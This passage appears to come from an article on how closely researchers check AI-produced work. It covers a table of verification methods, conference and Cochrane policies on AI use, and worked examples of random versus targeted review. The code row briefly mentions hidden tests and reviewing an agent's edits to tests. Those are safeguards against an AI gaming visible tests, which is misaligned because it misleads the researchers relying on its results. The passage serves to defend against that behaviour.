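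| Code | A test that the old code fails, plus hidden tests | The change, including any edits to tests | Full for a small change, and for the critical parts of a large one | Other people will rely on the code, or the agent could see the tests |
| Statistical analysis | Independent recomputation, and simulated data with a known answer | The case counts and the list of analytic choices | Full | The result is surprising, or one choice decides it |
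| Labels | A random reference sample that people label without seeing the AI's answers | The coding rules and the disagreements | Sampled | The analysis compares groups, or the topic, prompt or model is new |
| Literature search | Known studies mixed into the records, and a second independent screener | The studies that the AI kept | Full for inclusions, sampled for exclusions | One missed study could change the conclusion |
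| Interpretation | A rival explanation, tested against a null model where possible | Each main claim and the evidence for it | Full for the main claims | The claim is new, or people will act on it |

Researchers can raise the level of review by reading all the output instead of a sample, adding a second reviewer, or having someone redo the analysis without seeing the original. Three circumstances justify this for any kind of output.

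High stakes increase L, which makes catching each error more valuable. When a method is new, the group doesn't yet know e or d, so it can review everything at first and cut back as more audits find no errors.

A surprising result is more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose 5% of an AI's analyses contain a serious error, and that half of the faulty analyses give a surprising result but only 2% of the sound ones do. Then 57% of the surprising results are wrong, compared with 2.6% of the others. But half of the errors are among the unsurprising results, so a group that checks surprising results more closely still needs to check the rest.

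How much review a task needs also depends on who does the reviewing. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 studies and found that the skill they mentioned most was knowing the subject well enough to judge the AI's output. A group without a demographer can rerun the marriage survey's code, but should get outside help reviewing the explanation.

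### The rules that institutions set

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted some of the strictest new rules. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes them as experiments, adopted because AI tools have made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding those problems. For the 2027 conference, nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, partly because authors should be willing to stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The call for papers holds authors fully responsible for the contents of their submissions and requires proofs complete enough for readers to verify the main claims.

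Each submission also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the problem, the results and the ideas behind the proofs. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

The video tests whether an author understands the paper, but the quality of the talk doesn't establish whether the proof is correct. The requirement also shifts some of the work of review to the authors. Explaining a paper takes little extra effort for someone who understands it and a lot for someone who doesn't.

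Even with the new rules, STOC received 1,665 submissions for 2027, according to its public list, up from about 800 in each of the two previous years. It had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new policies. If each video lasts 20 to 30 minutes, watching them all once would take 555 to 833 hours. STOC therefore has the same requirements for every author but lets reviewers decide where to spend their time. It suggests using the videos particularly when reviewers suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper.

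Guidance on evidence synthesis comes closest to scaling review to the task. In 2025, Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, and three similar organisations issued a joint position supporting RAISE, a set of recommendations for the responsible use of AI in this field. The position (Flemyng et al.) requires human oversight of all AI use and holds authors accountable for the decision to use AI as well as for the findings. Authors should also consider who will use the synthesis, how much error they can tolerate in its conclusions, and what could reduce the risk. These questions amount to estimating L and d before delegating.

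The position's reporting rules also depend on what the AI is used for. Authors must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgments, such as whether a study is eligible, but generally don't have to mention help with spelling or grammar. They may need to pilot a tool on their own topic, and if so, they have to decide whether the pilot is worth the effort. Cochrane's *A framework for selecting and using AI tools* lists five things to examine: the tool's purpose, where its training and test data came from, whether it performs well enough, whether its users can operate it competently, and how open its documentation and licences are.

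Authors often lack the numbers to make this decision. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 89% of people who produce reviews and guidelines had used an automation tool, but many had abandoned one, most often because they didn't know enough about how well it worked. Their project, CESAR, is meant to supply this information by testing several AI tools at once against a shared control group. It can add or drop tools as results come in.

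Publishers' policies tend to apply one rule to everything. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many computer science journals and conference proceedings, has a single authorship policy. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes the updated version, which sets expectations for responsible use rather than asking authors to disclose every use of a language model.

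*Preparing for FAccT 2027* (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in policy at FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The 2026 conference prohibited text generated by language models. The 2027 conference allows it if authors disclose substantive uses and remain fully responsible for the work. The same rule covers an AI-written background section and an AI-written statistical analysis, and it leaves authors to decide how much checking each part needs.

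### The case for the same review everywhere

One reason to set a single rule is that whoever signs a paper answers for all of it, including the parts that seemed too routine to check. A single rule is also easier to enforce. An editor can confirm that two people screened every record, but would struggle to confirm that the authors estimated L honestly, especially when a low estimate saved them a week of work. Feigh adds that employers must also give the people held responsible the time, training and authority to check the work.

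Scaling review also requires knowing where errors are likely, and people often don't. In the Kosmos evaluation, a reviewer who checked only the synthesis statements would have missed most of the errors. In the experiment on misplaced trust, reviewers corrected the wrong figure every time they looked up a line that exposed it. They missed 16 wrong figures, all in reviews where they never looked at such a line.

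The people who most need to check AI output may be the least likely to do it. *The verification divide* summarises a theoretical result from *Delegation and Verification Under AI*: people who are poor at checking have reason to delegate more and oversee less, and the quality of their work falls. The article also describes a trial in Kenya in which small-business owners received advice from GPT-4. The strongest performers did roughly 15% better with the advice, and those who had been struggling did nearly 10% worse.

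Under uniform review, though, checks strict enough for a clinical guideline would waste days on a script that someone will run once, leaving reviewers less time and attention for the guideline. A uniform rule also prevents a group from adjusting its checks as it learns its own error rates.

A group can get much of the benefit of both targeted and random review by spending most of its review time on the riskiest work and the remainder on a random sample of everything else. Suppose a laboratory produces 100 AI outputs a month and can check 20. It believes that 20 are risky, with an error rate of 30%, and that the other 80 have an error rate of 5%. If its reviewers catch every error in the outputs they check, the laboratory can expect to find six errors by checking the 20 risky outputs, or two by checking 20 chosen at random from all 100.

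But suppose the laboratory is wrong, and 20% of the supposedly safe outputs contain errors. If it checks only the risky outputs, it will never discover any of these 16 errors. If it moves five of its 20 checks to randomly chosen safe outputs, it has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one error among them in the first month and a 97% chance within three months. It will catch an average of 1.5 fewer errors each month among the risky outputs, but the errors found by the random checks will partly offset this. One error in the first 15 random checks wouldn't prove that the 5% estimate was wrong, but three or four would be a good reason to revise it and check that kind of output more often.
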